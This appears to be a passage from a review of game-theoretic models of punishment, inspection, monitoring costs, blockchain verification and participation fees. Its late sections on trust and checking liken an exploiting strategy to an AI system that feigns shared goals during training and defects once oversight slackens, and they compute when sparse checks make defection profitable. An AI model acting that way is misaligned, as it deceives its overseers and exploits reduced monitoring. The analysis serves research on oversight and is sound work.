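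The payment and the second-order fine are fixed amounts whatever the other agents do, so the same inequality reverses for every agent at once. This jump is therefore not a fold, and the payoffs give no reason to expect hysteresis. Even so, raising the fine again would not bring punishers back once they had died out, because agents in this model can only imitate strategies that their neighbours use. Some cooperators remain after the jump, because at r = 4, the value in these runs, they can survive on the grid without any punishment.

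Perc also found that a fund could stay solvent with up to half the population defecting, but not with even a small share of second-order free riders.

A fund can also spend too much of its budget on punishing second-order free riders. Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, varied how a fund divided its budget between punishing them and punishing defectors. Punishers took over abruptly once the share spent on second-order free riders was large enough, but disappeared again when that share was nearly the whole budget.

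### When a higher fine lowers cooperation

On a grid, pool punishers can survive without fining second-order free riders. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) maps the outcomes over a wide range of fines and costs. At r = 2 and r = 3.5, only defectors remain once the standing cost passes a threshold that rises roughly in proportion to the fine. At r = 3.8, a high cost eliminates the punishers but leaves a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

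At lower costs and high fines, the three strategies displace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Second-order free riders displace punishers because they don't pay to punish, punishers displace defectors by fining them, and defectors displace second-order free riders, who issue no fines. All three survive as patches that move across the grid.

Raising the standing cost in this state can increase cooperation before destroying it. At r = 2 and a high fine, a rising cost abruptly turns the three-way mixture into a population of punishers only, all of whom contribute. The higher cost makes punishers less able to suppress defectors, who then eliminate the second-order free riders that had been displacing the punishers. If the cost keeps rising, the population switches just as abruptly to universal defection, so contributions reach 100% shortly before they fall to zero.

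Raising the fine can also do harm. At r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.4, punishers come close to taking over the whole grid as the fine increases. Over the next range of fines, either everyone ends up punishing or everyone ends up defecting, depending on chance. Just above a fine of 1.30, almost everyone defects. The higher fine holds back defectors, which lets second-order free riders survive and undermine the punishers.

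Peer punishment can also backfire, depending on who punishes. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) compared grids on which cooperators punished with grids on which defectors did. Cooperation rose steadily with the fine when cooperators punished. When defectors punished, cooperation jumped as the fine rose, then declined, and then returned to its level without punishment. Defectors who punish also fine each other, so a large enough fine drives them out and leaves the other defectors unpunished. Punishment by defectors had an effect only when its cost was below about 0.095 at r = 3.8.

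### Waiting for others to punish

A punisher who acts alone bears the whole cost, and so has a reason to wait for others. In Huang, Chen and Wang's model, conditional punishers monitor their group, at a standing cost of 0.05, and punish only if enough unconditional punishers are present. When one was enough, populations ended in cooperation from 62.3% of starting mixtures, compared with 51.5% when there were no conditional punishers. When three were needed, the share fell to 44.0%.

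These percentages are rough. Huang and colleagues also report 48.4% for a case without conditional punishers that differs from the 51.5% case only in the cost of watching. No agent bears that cost in either case, so the two figures should match. The difference between 62.3% and 44.0% is much larger than this discrepancy. But the comparison with 51.5% is less exact, because adding a fourth strategy also changes the set of starting mixtures.

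With a high quorum, conditional punishers spend most of their time as second-order free riders. Raising the cost of watching shrank the cooperative basin when one unconditional punisher was enough, but enlarged it when three were needed by driving out these agents, who rarely punished anyone.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, were more optimistic about coordination. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) disputes this for populations where defectors can retaliate. Salahshour also allowed defectors to punish cooperators, but cooperators who punished could still take over if contributions and punishment were both productive enough.

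Punishers can also adjust their punishment to how many agents contribute, rather than how many punish. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, simulated peer punishers who doubled both their fines and their spending in some groups. When they did this in groups where at least half the members contributed, defectors abruptly lost their dominance at a fine of 0.46. The fine had to reach 0.54 when they did it in groups where most members defected. Punishers who targeted the more cooperative groups spent most at the borders between cooperators and defectors, where they could gain ground, while those who targeted the less cooperative groups wasted their spending deep inside areas occupied by defectors.

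An adjustable system like this can introduce its own instabilities. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025), the intensity of punishment changes with the level of cooperation. Depending on the parameters, the result is a steady mixture, bistability or endless cycles.

### Fixed neighbours and rare mutations

The formula for y* assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. With fixed neighbours, peer punishers can defeat second-order free riders without fining them. In the process Helbing and colleagues describe, defectors first overrun most of the grid, leaving small islands of contributors. Chance then makes each island either all punishers or all second-order free riders, so the two types face the surrounding defectors separately. If the fine is high enough, the punishers' islands grow while the others shrink.

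A per-violation cost can still remove cooperation when agents have fixed neighbours. In a well-mixed population, punishers pay less as defectors become rare. On a grid, punishers at the edge of a cluster still have defectors next to them and keep paying, so a high enough cost can make the cluster shrink. In Lee and colleagues' simulations at r = 2.5, the population reverted to defection once the cost of punishing passed about 0.7. At r = 3.8, Helbing and colleagues found that a large enough fine could make up for any cost, so the limit depends on the size of the fine and the return on the project.

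Salahshour found that punishment had to be more effective to take hold on a grid than in a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) reports that population structure promotes cooperation when punishment is strong but slightly hinders it when punishment is mild.

The higher of Lee and colleagues' two critical fines also depends on the starting pattern. It fell from 0.54 to 0.51 when they began with solid blocks of each strategy instead of a random mix. Letting agents switch strategy at random once in a million updates changed neither threshold. More frequent random switching keeps producing new defectors. In a well-mixed population, punishers then keep giving up payoff to punish them, which favours second-order free riders. But Szolnoki and colleagues note that on a grid, rare defectors can speed up the extinction of second-order free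 riders, because only punishers can resist defectors.

Small simulations can give the wrong result. In one of their cases, a 390 by 390 grid of agents with a random start ended with only punishers, which looked like a complete success for the fund. The three-way cycle was the more stable outcome, but random starts led to it reliably only on grids more than 1,500 agents wide.

### False accusations

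Hintze and Adami's punishers never overlook a defector or fine a contributor by mistake. If their formula is extended so that punishers overlook half of all defectors, and pay only when they fine someone, the effect is the same as halving p. With everyone willing to punish and k = 0.2, the tolerated share falls from 60% to 40%, but the per-violation cost still can't remove the cooperative state by itself.

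False accusations can. Suppose punishers wrongly fine a share e of contributors. They then have to pay for punishing even when nobody defects, and honest agents pay fines too. At full cooperation, the advantage of cooperating becomes

s − 1 + p[b(1 − e) − ke]

False accusations make punishers bear part of the per-violation cost k even when everyone contributes, so the condition for stability now depends on k. With s = 0.8, b = 0.8 and p = 1, cooperation becomes unstable at k = 5.2 if punishers wrongly fine 10% of contributors, and at k = 2.2 if they wrongly fine 20%.

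## The cost of checking a partner

Hintze and Adami's punishers see everyone's contributions for free and pay only to punish. In many settings the larger cost is finding out what a partner did, for instance by auditing its accounts or rerunning its calculations. Game theorists study this cost with the inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the game to Cold War work on arms-control treaties and lists tax audits and quality control among its later uses.

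### The inspection game

An agent chooses whether to cheat, and an inspector chooses whether to check, without either seeing the other's choice. Cheating earns the agent g, but an agent caught by a check pays a fine F, which is larger than g. Checking costs the inspector m and, if the agent has cheated, saves the inspector a loss of L.

No pair of fixed choices lasts. If the inspector always checks, the agent stays honest and the checks are wasted. If the inspector never checks, the agent cheats, and checking becomes worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, each side randomises in a way that leaves the other with no preferred choice. The inspector is indifferent when the probability of cheating times L equals m, and the agent is indifferent when the probability of inspection times F equals g. As long as m is below L, this gives

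cheating = m/L, inspection = g/F

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the same solution for crime and policing. With L = 10, g = 2 and F = 8, the solution gives the following figures.

| Cost of a check, m | Cheating | Inspection | Inspector's expected loss | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 1 | 0 |
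| 5 | 50% | 25% | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 25% | 9 | 0 |
| 11 | 100% | 0% | 10 | 2 |

Cheating rises steadily as checks become more expensive, but the inspection rate stays at 25% until m reaches 10, then drops to zero. The agent's gain also jumps at that point, while the inspector's loss stops rising. Whether the breakdown counts as sharp therefore depends on which variable one measures.

The drop in inspections is reversible. There is only one equilibrium on each side of m = L, so inspections resume at the same cost where they stopped. More cheating makes checking more worthwhile, and more checking discourages cheating. This negative feedback prevents two stable states from coexisting.

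The solution also implies that a higher fine reduces inspection but leaves cheating unchanged, an observation that Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit to the political scientist George Tsebelis. The result is different in the version they analyse, where the inspector keeps the fine. A higher fine then makes checking more profitable and reduces cheating. Their version also allows for checks that miss some violations. A check that misses half of all cheating halves the critical cost, to 5 in the example.

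An inspector can deter all cheating by committing in advance to check slightly more than 25% of the time. This costs about 0.25m on average, compared with an expected loss of m without commitment. The commitment is worthwhile until 0.25m reaches 10, so the critical cost rises from 10 to 40. Cheating, which rises gradually without commitment, now stays at zero until m reaches 40 and then jumps to 100%. The commitment must be binding, because once nobody cheats, each check seems wasteful to the inspector.

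In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model of large populations that learn by imitation, cheating rises until inspectors respond, then falls until they relax. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so the population never settles at the equilibrium. A sudden rise in cheating can therefore occur while every cost stays constant.

In finite populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies on each side, and imitation cannot bring it back. High fines then do suppress cheating, and so do fines barely larger than the gain from cheating. Everyone is most likely to end up cheating when fines are moderate.

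Ishikawa and Fontanari also find a sharp threshold when inspectors are far rarer than the agents they watch. The inspectors all settle on one behaviour before the larger population has changed much. If the share of agents cheating starts below m/L, the inspectors stop checking and cheating takes over. If it starts above m/L, they all check and cheating dies out. With L = 10 and 30% of agents cheating at the start, cheating disappears at m = 2.9 and becomes universal at m = 3.1, far below the critical cost of 10 in the equilibrium analysis.

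### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains are a real case where participants skip checks that take computing work. A blockchain is a shared ledger. In the designs discussed here, computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions to it and earn a reward for each block they add. Miners are also supposed to check each other's blocks by rerunning the transactions, but nobody pays them for that. Rational miners therefore have good reason to accept blocks they haven't checked, a problem that Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named the verifier's dilemma.

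The inspection game explains why honest behaviour makes the problem worse. A check is worth its cost only if the probability of an invalid block is at least m/L. When every block is valid, that probability is zero, so any positive cost is too high.

By July 2015, miners with about half of Bitcoin's computing power were extending blocks without fully validating them. This was discovered that month, when a small miner produced an invalid block just after new rules took effect. The invalid branch grew to six blocks, and several large miners lost over $50,000 in income. Before the invalid block appeared, the ledger did not show which miners were checking blocks.

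*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much a miner gains by skipping verification. The study measured the computing time of about 324,000 transactions on Ethereum, which still relied on miners then, and used the results to simulate ten equally powerful miners, one of whom never verified blocks. At the block size of the time, verification took about 0.23 seconds per block, and skipping it raised a miner's income by less than 2%. With blocks 16 times larger, verification took 3.18 seconds and the gain was about 22%. The gain grew steadily with verification time, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

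Smaller miners gained more from skipping verification, because more of the blocks they receive come from others. Spreading verification over four processors roughly halved the gain.

The dilemma may still produce a sharp breakdown. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) points out that a miner's best choice depends on what the others do. If most miners verify, they reject anything built on an invalid block, and a miner who built on one without checking loses its reward. If most don't, a miner who refuses to extend an invalid branch may lose instead. This is positive feedback, so skipping verification could spread suddenly once enough miners do it. Alharby and colleagues' simulation doesn't test for this, because it had only one miner skipping verification alongside nine honest verifiers.

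Alharby and colleagues' most effective remedy was to insert invalid blocks on purpose. When 4% of the network's computing power was used only to produce invalid blocks, a miner that skipped verification and held a tenth of the total power lost about 5% of its income at the original block size. With the larger blocks, it still gained 13.6%. In the inspection game, planted faults keep violations likely enough to justify checking even when no one is really cheating. They also waste honest miners' time, and the researchers expect Ethereum to be reluctant to adopt them.

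A similar problem affects optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside the main blockchain to save capacity. An operator called an aggregator posts results with a deposit, and validators usually have seven days to challenge an error. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) shows that honesty is the equilibrium when checking is free, but not when it has a cost.

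In Landis's example, a check costs 1/24 of the deposit, a successful challenge earns the validator half the deposit, and a successful attack earns the aggregator 24 times the deposit. The paper gives a solution in which the aggregator cheats about 30% of the time. But at that rate the validator would earn more by always checking, so the solution isn't an equilibrium. Both sides are indifferent when the aggregator cheats one time in 12 and the validator checks 96% of the time. Some cheating remains, so Landis's general conclusion still holds. Once a check costs more than half the deposit, validators stop checking.

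Random checks by a program would also need to cover more than 96% of cases in this example, so they would save very little. Landis suggests hiding rewards that are worth at least as much as a check costs and that only a genuine check would find. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests that validators must answer in time or pay a penalty. Both schemes give validators a reason to stay alert even when no one cheats.

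### Checking in repeated games

Agents who meet repeatedly can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. The folk theorems of game theory show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way, but they usually assume that everyone sees what the others did. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that cooperative equilibria can also exist when observing another player reduces the observer's payoff, under conditions such as communication or a random signal.

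Extra conditions matter because a player who is sure that its partner cooperated learns nothing from a check. Communication can help if partners occasionally vary their behaviour and later compare what they saw, since a player who didn't check may give the wrong answer. The theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not whether simple agents would reach one or how cooperation would fail as the cost of checking rose.

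Perret and colleagues study this with an evolutionary model. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0. In the Snowdrift game, S is positive, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, T is below 1, so the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate.

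Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last action. To know what that action was, it has to check in every round, at a cost of m each time. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate earn 1 − m each, while unconditional cooperators in the same population earn 1. Like pool punishers, the checkers are therefore at a disadvantage even when nobody defects.

Perret and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring. Their trusting strategy plays tit-for-tat until it has seen three more cooperative actions than defections from its partner. After that it cooperates and checks its partner's action with probability p = 25% each round. If a check reveals a defection, the strategy returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Over 50 rounds with a reliable partner, it makes about 15 checks, while tit-for-tat makes 50. The model also includes an exploiting strategy,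 which cooperates until it has earned trust and then always defects.

In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat became less common as the cost of checking rose. The trusting strategy was the most common at intermediate costs and remained frequent at high costs, where unconditional defection was the most common. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies raised cooperation at every cost examined, so the benefit of checking less outweighed the damage from exploiters.

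A checking cost of 0.25 nearly eliminated tit-for-tat in many Stag Hunts, but this harmed cooperation less than in the prisoner's dilemma. Unconditional cooperators do well in a Stag Hunt once cooperation is established, and the checking cost doesn't reduce their payoffs because they never check their partners. Trust therefore added little to cooperation in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift examples.

Mistakes made trust more useful. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates and cooperation breaks down. A trusting player doesn't notice accidental defections in rounds it doesn't check. The trusting strategy became less common as the error rate rose, but it was still frequent when 5% of actions were errors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it increased cooperation most at error rates of 2–3%. In the Stag Hunt, it helped only when agents made errors.

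The declines in these results are gradual, but the method could not have produced a true jump. Perret and colleagues assume that new strategies appear so rarely that everyone in the population nearly always uses the same one, and they calculate the share of time the population spends on each. Those shares vary smoothly with the cost of checking, even though any one population switches abruptly between states such as universal trust and universal defection.

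### Sharing the cost of a check

Agents can also save money by sharing information, since one check can serve many agents. In *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016), players pay monitors for information on other players' reputations and help only those in good standing. A monitor can save money by observing fewer interactions and making up the remaining ratings. Competition for clients limits this only if players switch monitors quickly compared with how fast they change their own behaviour. Cooperation also needs enough conditional cooperators at the start.

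The effect of a higher monitoring cost depended on how monitors rated someone who helped a player with a bad reputation. When they rated such help as good, they monitored less as the cost rose, and cooperation needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost to survive. When they rated it as bad, monitoring stayed frequent. Under this stricter rule, one disagreement between monitors leads to others, because a player who helps someone with a disputed reputation gets a disputed reputation too. Clients therefore kept demanding accurate information. Cooperation was still lower than under the milder rule, so frequent monitoring is not a reliable sign of healthy cooperation.

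### Trust between users and AI creators

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply trust as reduced monitoring to people who use AI systems and the companies that create them. A user and a creator interact for ten rounds. A creator supplies either safe or unsafe systems throughout, and a user follows one of five strategies:

- Always adopt the system, without checking.
- Never adopt it.
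- Play tit-for-tat, which means adopting at first, checking every round and continuing only if the last system was safe.
- Trust, which means playing tit-for-tat until three consecutive rounds have been safe, then adopting and checking only 25% of the time.
- Distrust, which means playing tit-for-tat until three consecutive rounds have been unsafe, then staying away and checking only 25% of the time.

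In most of the simulations, a user gains 4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A creator earns 4 when a user adopts its system. Making a system safe costs the creator 0.5, and a regulator fines unsafe creators 0.1. If a check costs m, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| User's strategy | User, safe creator | Safe creator | User, unsafe creator | Unsafe creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
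| Always adopt | 4 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 − m | 3.5 | −0.08 − m | 0.39 |
| Trust | 4 − 0.475m | 3.5 | −0.08 − m | 0.39 |
| Distrust | 4 − m | 3.5 | −0.08 − 0.475m | 0.39 |

A creator earns more by selling unsafe systems to users who always adopt, because the fine is smaller than the cost of safety. Users who check abandon an unsafe creator after one round, so safety becomes more profitable once about 11% of users check, if the rest always adopt. But users who check earn less than those who always adopt, who are in effect second-order free riders.

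Bashir and colleagues identify three outcomes that can be stable:

- Creators are safe and users always adopt. This is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety.
- Creators are unsafe and users always adopt. This is stable if the fine is below the cost of safety and unsafe systems still do users some good.
- Creators are unsafe and users never adopt. This is stable if unsafe systems harm users.

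None of these conditions involves the cost of checking. That cost affects which outcome a population reaches, and how.

With replicator dynamics and equal shares of every strategy at the start, a low checking cost led to safe creators and mostly distrusting users. At m = 0.5, the population cycled. Users stopped checking when creators were safe, creators then turned unsafe, and creators became safe again when distrusting users returned. At m = 1, users also stopped checking and creators turned unsafe, but users then gave up on the technology and creators stayed unsafe.

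The payoffs in the table suggest why. At m = 0.5, distrust is the most profitable strategy whenever between 8% and 49% of creators are safe, so checkers have time to spread as safety declines. At m = 1, it is the most profitable only when between about 16% and 20% of creators are safe. Above m = 1.07, which is close to the cost at which the simulated population collapsed, a strategy that involves checking is never the most profitable, whatever the mix of creators.

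The good outcome that the simulation shows at low cost may also be long-lasting rather than permanent. With a fine of 0.1, no state in which all creators are safe meets the conditions for stability if checking has any cost. Users who adopt blindly still have an advantage, but it is proportional to m, so they spread slowly when the cost is low.

Recovery from collapse would be difficult. When all creators are unsafe and nobody adopts, a user who tries tit-for-tat loses 0.08 a round even if checks are free, and a creator who turns safe loses 0.5. Cutting the cost of checking to zero therefore wouldn't restore adoption. This follows from Bashir and colleagues' stability conditions, but they didn't test it directly because they started each run from equal shares.

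They also calculated long-run averages for finite populations, using the rare-mutation method that Perret and colleagues used. Adoption declined as the cost of checking rose. Trusting and distrusting users were the most common only when that cost was below about 0.2, but having these strategies available raised adoption at every cost.

### Learning to check

Bashir and colleagues then replaced imitation with Q-learning, using 100 users and 100 creators. Each agent now chose the strategy it rated best instead of following the logit rule, except for a small share of random choices set by the exploration rate.

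These agents kept cooperating at higher values of m. In the base case, creators were still mostly safe at m = 1 because enough trusting users remained. At m = 1.5, fewer users were trusting and more creators were unsafe. At m = 2, users who checked soon disappeared, creators became unsafe and users stopped adopting. The outcome varied considerably with how the agents learned.

| Learning rate | Exploration rate | Result |
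|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | Collapse at m = 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 56% of creators still safe at m = 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1% | Collapse at m = 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | Collapse at m = 1.0 |

Bashir and colleagues attribute this to the variety of strategies in use. Fast learners discover that adopting blindly works slightly better than checking, so checking dies out. Exploration keeps some users checking. At an exploration rate of 10%, about 6% of users follow one of the three checking strategies by chance, more than half of the 11% needed to keep creators safe.

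Exploration had the opposite effect in the minimal model, where noise lowered the critical cost. Here, exploration preserves checkers who would otherwise disappear because of their payoffs. More exploration can therefore strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on which behaviour it preserves.

It is hard to tell how sharp these collapses are. The partial decline at m = 1.5 in the base case looks gradual, but the figures are averages over 50 runs, which can hide jumps in individual runs.

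### What occasional checks protect and what they expose

Very few checks are enough to deter cheating in a long relationship. Suppose a partner considers defecting from now on, and that the first check to notice ends cooperation for good. In the notation of Perret and colleagues, it earns T a round until that check, compared with 1 a round for cooperating. If the relationship lasts r rounds on average and could end after any of them, defecting doesn't pay as long as the checking probability is at least

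p = (T − 1)/(r − 1)

With T = 1.5, the required checking rate is about 1% for relationships that average 50 rounds, 12.5% for five rounds and 50% for two. Occasional checks therefore protect long relationships but offer little protection in short ones.

Checks also limit how long exploitation lasts. In a 50-round game, a trusting agent that checks 25% of the time suffers about four rounds of defection before noticing. At 4%, it suffers about 21 rounds of defection out of the 47 that remain after trust begins. Perret and colleagues found that lowering the checking rate from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation to defect is greater and exploiters pose a greater threat to trusting agents.

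If an agent gradually checks less as the cost rises, a self-interested partner keeps cooperating until the checking rate falls below the threshold, then suddenly defects. Restoring the old checking rate may not repair the relationship, because an agent using the trusting strategy never trusts a partner again after discovering that it defected. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues other goals once they watch it less closely.

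In the model of users and AI creators, each creator is either safe or unsafe throughout, so a trusting user never faces the risk that a creator will turn unsafe after earning its trust. With the same payoffs, a creator that did so would earn about 2.40 a round from a user who checks 25% of the time, compared with 3.5 for staying safe. If the user checked only 3% of the time, the creator would earn about 3.55, slightly more than by staying safe.

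## Participation fees, exit and the cost of keeping links

A participation fee, unlike the cost of checking, falls on both cooperators and defectors, so it favours neither within a single encounter. It can still end cooperation by making a relationship not worth preserving, or by driving out members whose payments the others must then cover. On a network, it can also remove the advantage of well-connected agents, whose behaviour others copy.

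### A fee on repeated exchange

Suppose two agents trade favours round after round. An agent loses c when it does a favour and gains b when it receives one. Each agent also pays a fee f in every round, for instance to a platform that records their dealings. If one agent cheats, the other leaves for good, and both get 0 from then on. An agent values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where d is its patience.

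An agent that keeps cooperating earns b − c − f a round, which is worth (b − c − f)/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats earns b − f once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore pays at least as well as cheating if

d ≥ c/(b − f)

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation requires a patience of 0.33 without a fee, 0.5 at a fee of 1 and 0.91 at a fee of 1.9. Solving the condition for the fee gives a critical value of b − c/d, where d is the agents' patience. Agents with d = 0.8 therefore stop cooperating at a fee of 1.75, although each still gains 0.25 a round from trading. Less patient agents lose more when cooperation ends. At d = 0.5, they stop cooperating at a fee of 1, when each still gains 1 a round.

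The fee has this effect only because the victim can leave. If both agents had to stay and keep paying, and the victim could retaliate only by withholding favours, the fee would cancel out and the condition would be d ≥ c/b at any fee. When agents can leave, a cheat risks losing the relationship, and the fee makes the relationship worth less. A better alternative elsewhere also reduces what the cheat stands to lose. If leaving is worth w a round instead of 0, the condition becomes d ≥ c/(b − f − w), so an outside offer of 0.5 raises the required d as much as a fee increase of 0.5.

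In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma end their association. This option improved the prospects for cooperation when the payoff for living alone was neither too high nor too low. A high payoff makes the relationship easy to give up, as in the condition above. A very low one presumably makes threats to leave unconvincing, because even mutual defection is better than being alone.

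A one-off fee for starting a relationship can support cooperation, whereas a fee for continuing one can undermine it. Suppose a cheat who loses its partner can immediately find another who will cooperate. It then loses nothing by being abandoned, so it has reason to cheat however patient it is. If each new relationship carries an entry fee E, cheating saves c now but incurs E in the next round, which is equivalent to losing dE now. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating when dE is at least c. With d = 0.8 and c = 1, an entry fee of 1.25 is enough.

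The condition on patience assumes a partner who is sure to cooperate. In a mixed population, a share x of agents cooperate and leave partners who cheat, while the rest always cheat. If partners meet at random and d = 0.8, cooperating pays better than cheating only when x is above 1/(8 − 4f). The table below shows this threshold.

| Fee f | Patience required | Gain from trade per round | Dividing line if d = 0.8 | Pairs cooperating if patience varies |
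|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 100% | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.1 | none | 18% |

As in the minimal model, everyone can still be cooperating as the dividing line approaches 100%. Abolishing the fee after a collapse lowers the dividing line only to 12.5%, so a few isolated cooperators cannot restore trade.

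The last column assumes that partners in each pair are equally patient and that patience varies evenly from 0.5 to 1 across pairs. The overall cooperation rate then declines gradually, from 100% at a fee of 1 to zero at a fee of 2, as it does in any pool of groups with different critical costs. The decline is steeper if agents meet at random and can't tell how patient a partner is, because impatient agents then cheat patient ones, and some patient agents stop cooperating in response. At a fee of 1.25, the cooperation rate is 67% instead of 86%.

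At the other extreme, as d approaches 1, the critical fee approaches b − c, the entire gain from trade. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated agents who never discount the future and choose each action based on the last round or two. Nowak raised the cost of a favour rather than charging a fee. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation stayed high until that cost reached 99.7% of the benefit.

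In these simulations, when the cost was 95% of the benefit, populations switched between almost full cooperation and almost none. Large populations with suitable mutation rates cooperated nearly all the time, while populations of 100 often failed to sustain cooperation. Cooperation usually ended because reciprocators drifted towards being too lenient, much as punishers drift towards not punishing. A patient population can therefore tolerate very high costs, but a small one may lose cooperation long before the cost reaches its theoretical limit.

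### When those who stay share the bill

Many oversight systems cost about the same however many agents use them. An auditor's salary or a logging server is an example. Suppose potential members value taking part at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1, and oversight costs F per potential member, regardless of how many join. Those who join split the bill equally, and each pays a fee p. Everyone who values membership at more than p stays, which is a share 1 − p of the population, so the fees cover the bill if

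p(1 − p) = F

| Bill F | Fee p | Participation | Participation below which the group unravels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| above 0.25 | none covers the bill | 0% | |

The last column comes from the equation's second solution. At F = 0.16, if participation falls from 80% to 70%, the fee rises to 0.23. Members then return, because 77% of the population is willing to pay that. If participation falls to 15%, the fee rises to 1.07, which is more than membership is worth to anyone, and everyone leaves. The two solutions meet in a fold at F = 0.25.

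Just past the fold, the collapse starts slowly. Suppose the bill is 0.26, everyone takes part at first, and the organisers reset the fee each month so that the current members cover the bill. Participation falls to 57% after four months, 52% after six, 48% after eight and 43% after ten, and nobody is left after fourteen. In the middle of this decline, the group loses only about two percentage points a month, which could easily be mistaken for levelling off.

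The jump occurs because the remaining members take over the payments of those who leave. If the fee were fixed at p regardless of membership, participation would be 1 − p, falling in a straight line as the fee rose. Differences between agents smoothed the decline in the repeated exchange, but here they do not remove the jump. They make it come earlier and with more warning. If everyone's value for membership instead lay in a narrower range, between 0.4 and 0.6, all would stay until the bill reached 0.4, and then all would leave.

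The group also collapses while its benefits still exceed the bill. With everyone in, membership is worth 0.5 on average, twice the bill at which the equal fee breaks down. A fee proportional to each member's value would keep everyone in until F = 0.5, but it would give members a reason to understate that value.

Cutting the bill from 0.26 back to 0.16 would not refill an empty group unless more than 20% of the population joined at once. A sponsor could solve this by guaranteeing that everyone who joins pays a fee of 0.20. The sponsor would cover the deficit only until participation reached 80%, when the fees would pay the whole bill.

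People withdrew more gradually in an experiment where one person's withdrawal did not raise the price for the others. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had groups of five contribute to a common pool for 25 rounds. In most groups, members could also vote on whether to share the doubled pool equally, favour above-average contributors or favour below-average contributors. A vote cost 0, 1 or 3 units from each round's endowment of 10.

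| Cost of a vote | Abstentions | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 6.99 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 6.44 |
| 3 | 40.0% | 5.12 |
| No voting, equal shares | | 3.88 |

Abstainers still received their share of the pool. In rounds at the highest cost that had both voters and abstainers, abstainers' return from the pool was 1.84 units higher than voters', and larger gaps preceded larger increases in abstention. Those who kept voting still mostly rewarded high contributors. There was no jump across the three cost levels tested, but three levels are too few to rule one out at a higher cost.

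In the evolutionary model that Salahshour and colleagues built for the experiment, a small voting cost could raise cooperation when agents responded strongly to payoffs and many voters were rewarding low contributors. In that case, the cost drove out more of those voters than others. The people in the experiment behaved more like the model's other case, in which the cost mainly drives out voters who support cooperation.

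### Threshold cascades

The shared bill is an example of a more general process that Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described using riots, strikes and people leaving a dull lecture. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group that must act before that person does. If a share r(t) is taking part at time t, the share taking part next is everyone whose threshold is r(t) or lower:

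r(t + 1) = G(r(t))

Here G(r) is the fraction of agents whose threshold is at most r. In the shared-bill example, an agent with value v takes part only if at least a fraction F/v of the population does, so G(r) = 1 − F/r. Applying this rule repeatedly with F = 0.26 gives the monthly figures above.

Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold for how many others must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only the first person riots. Similarly, when people are leaving a group, one member who is slightly more willing to stay can prevent a complete exodus, and an observer who knew only the members' average willingness to stay could not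 have predicted it.

More variation in people's thresholds can trigger a cascade as well as soften one. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot were normally distributed with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100, which is another fold. A wider spread creates more people with very low thresholds, who can set off the rest.

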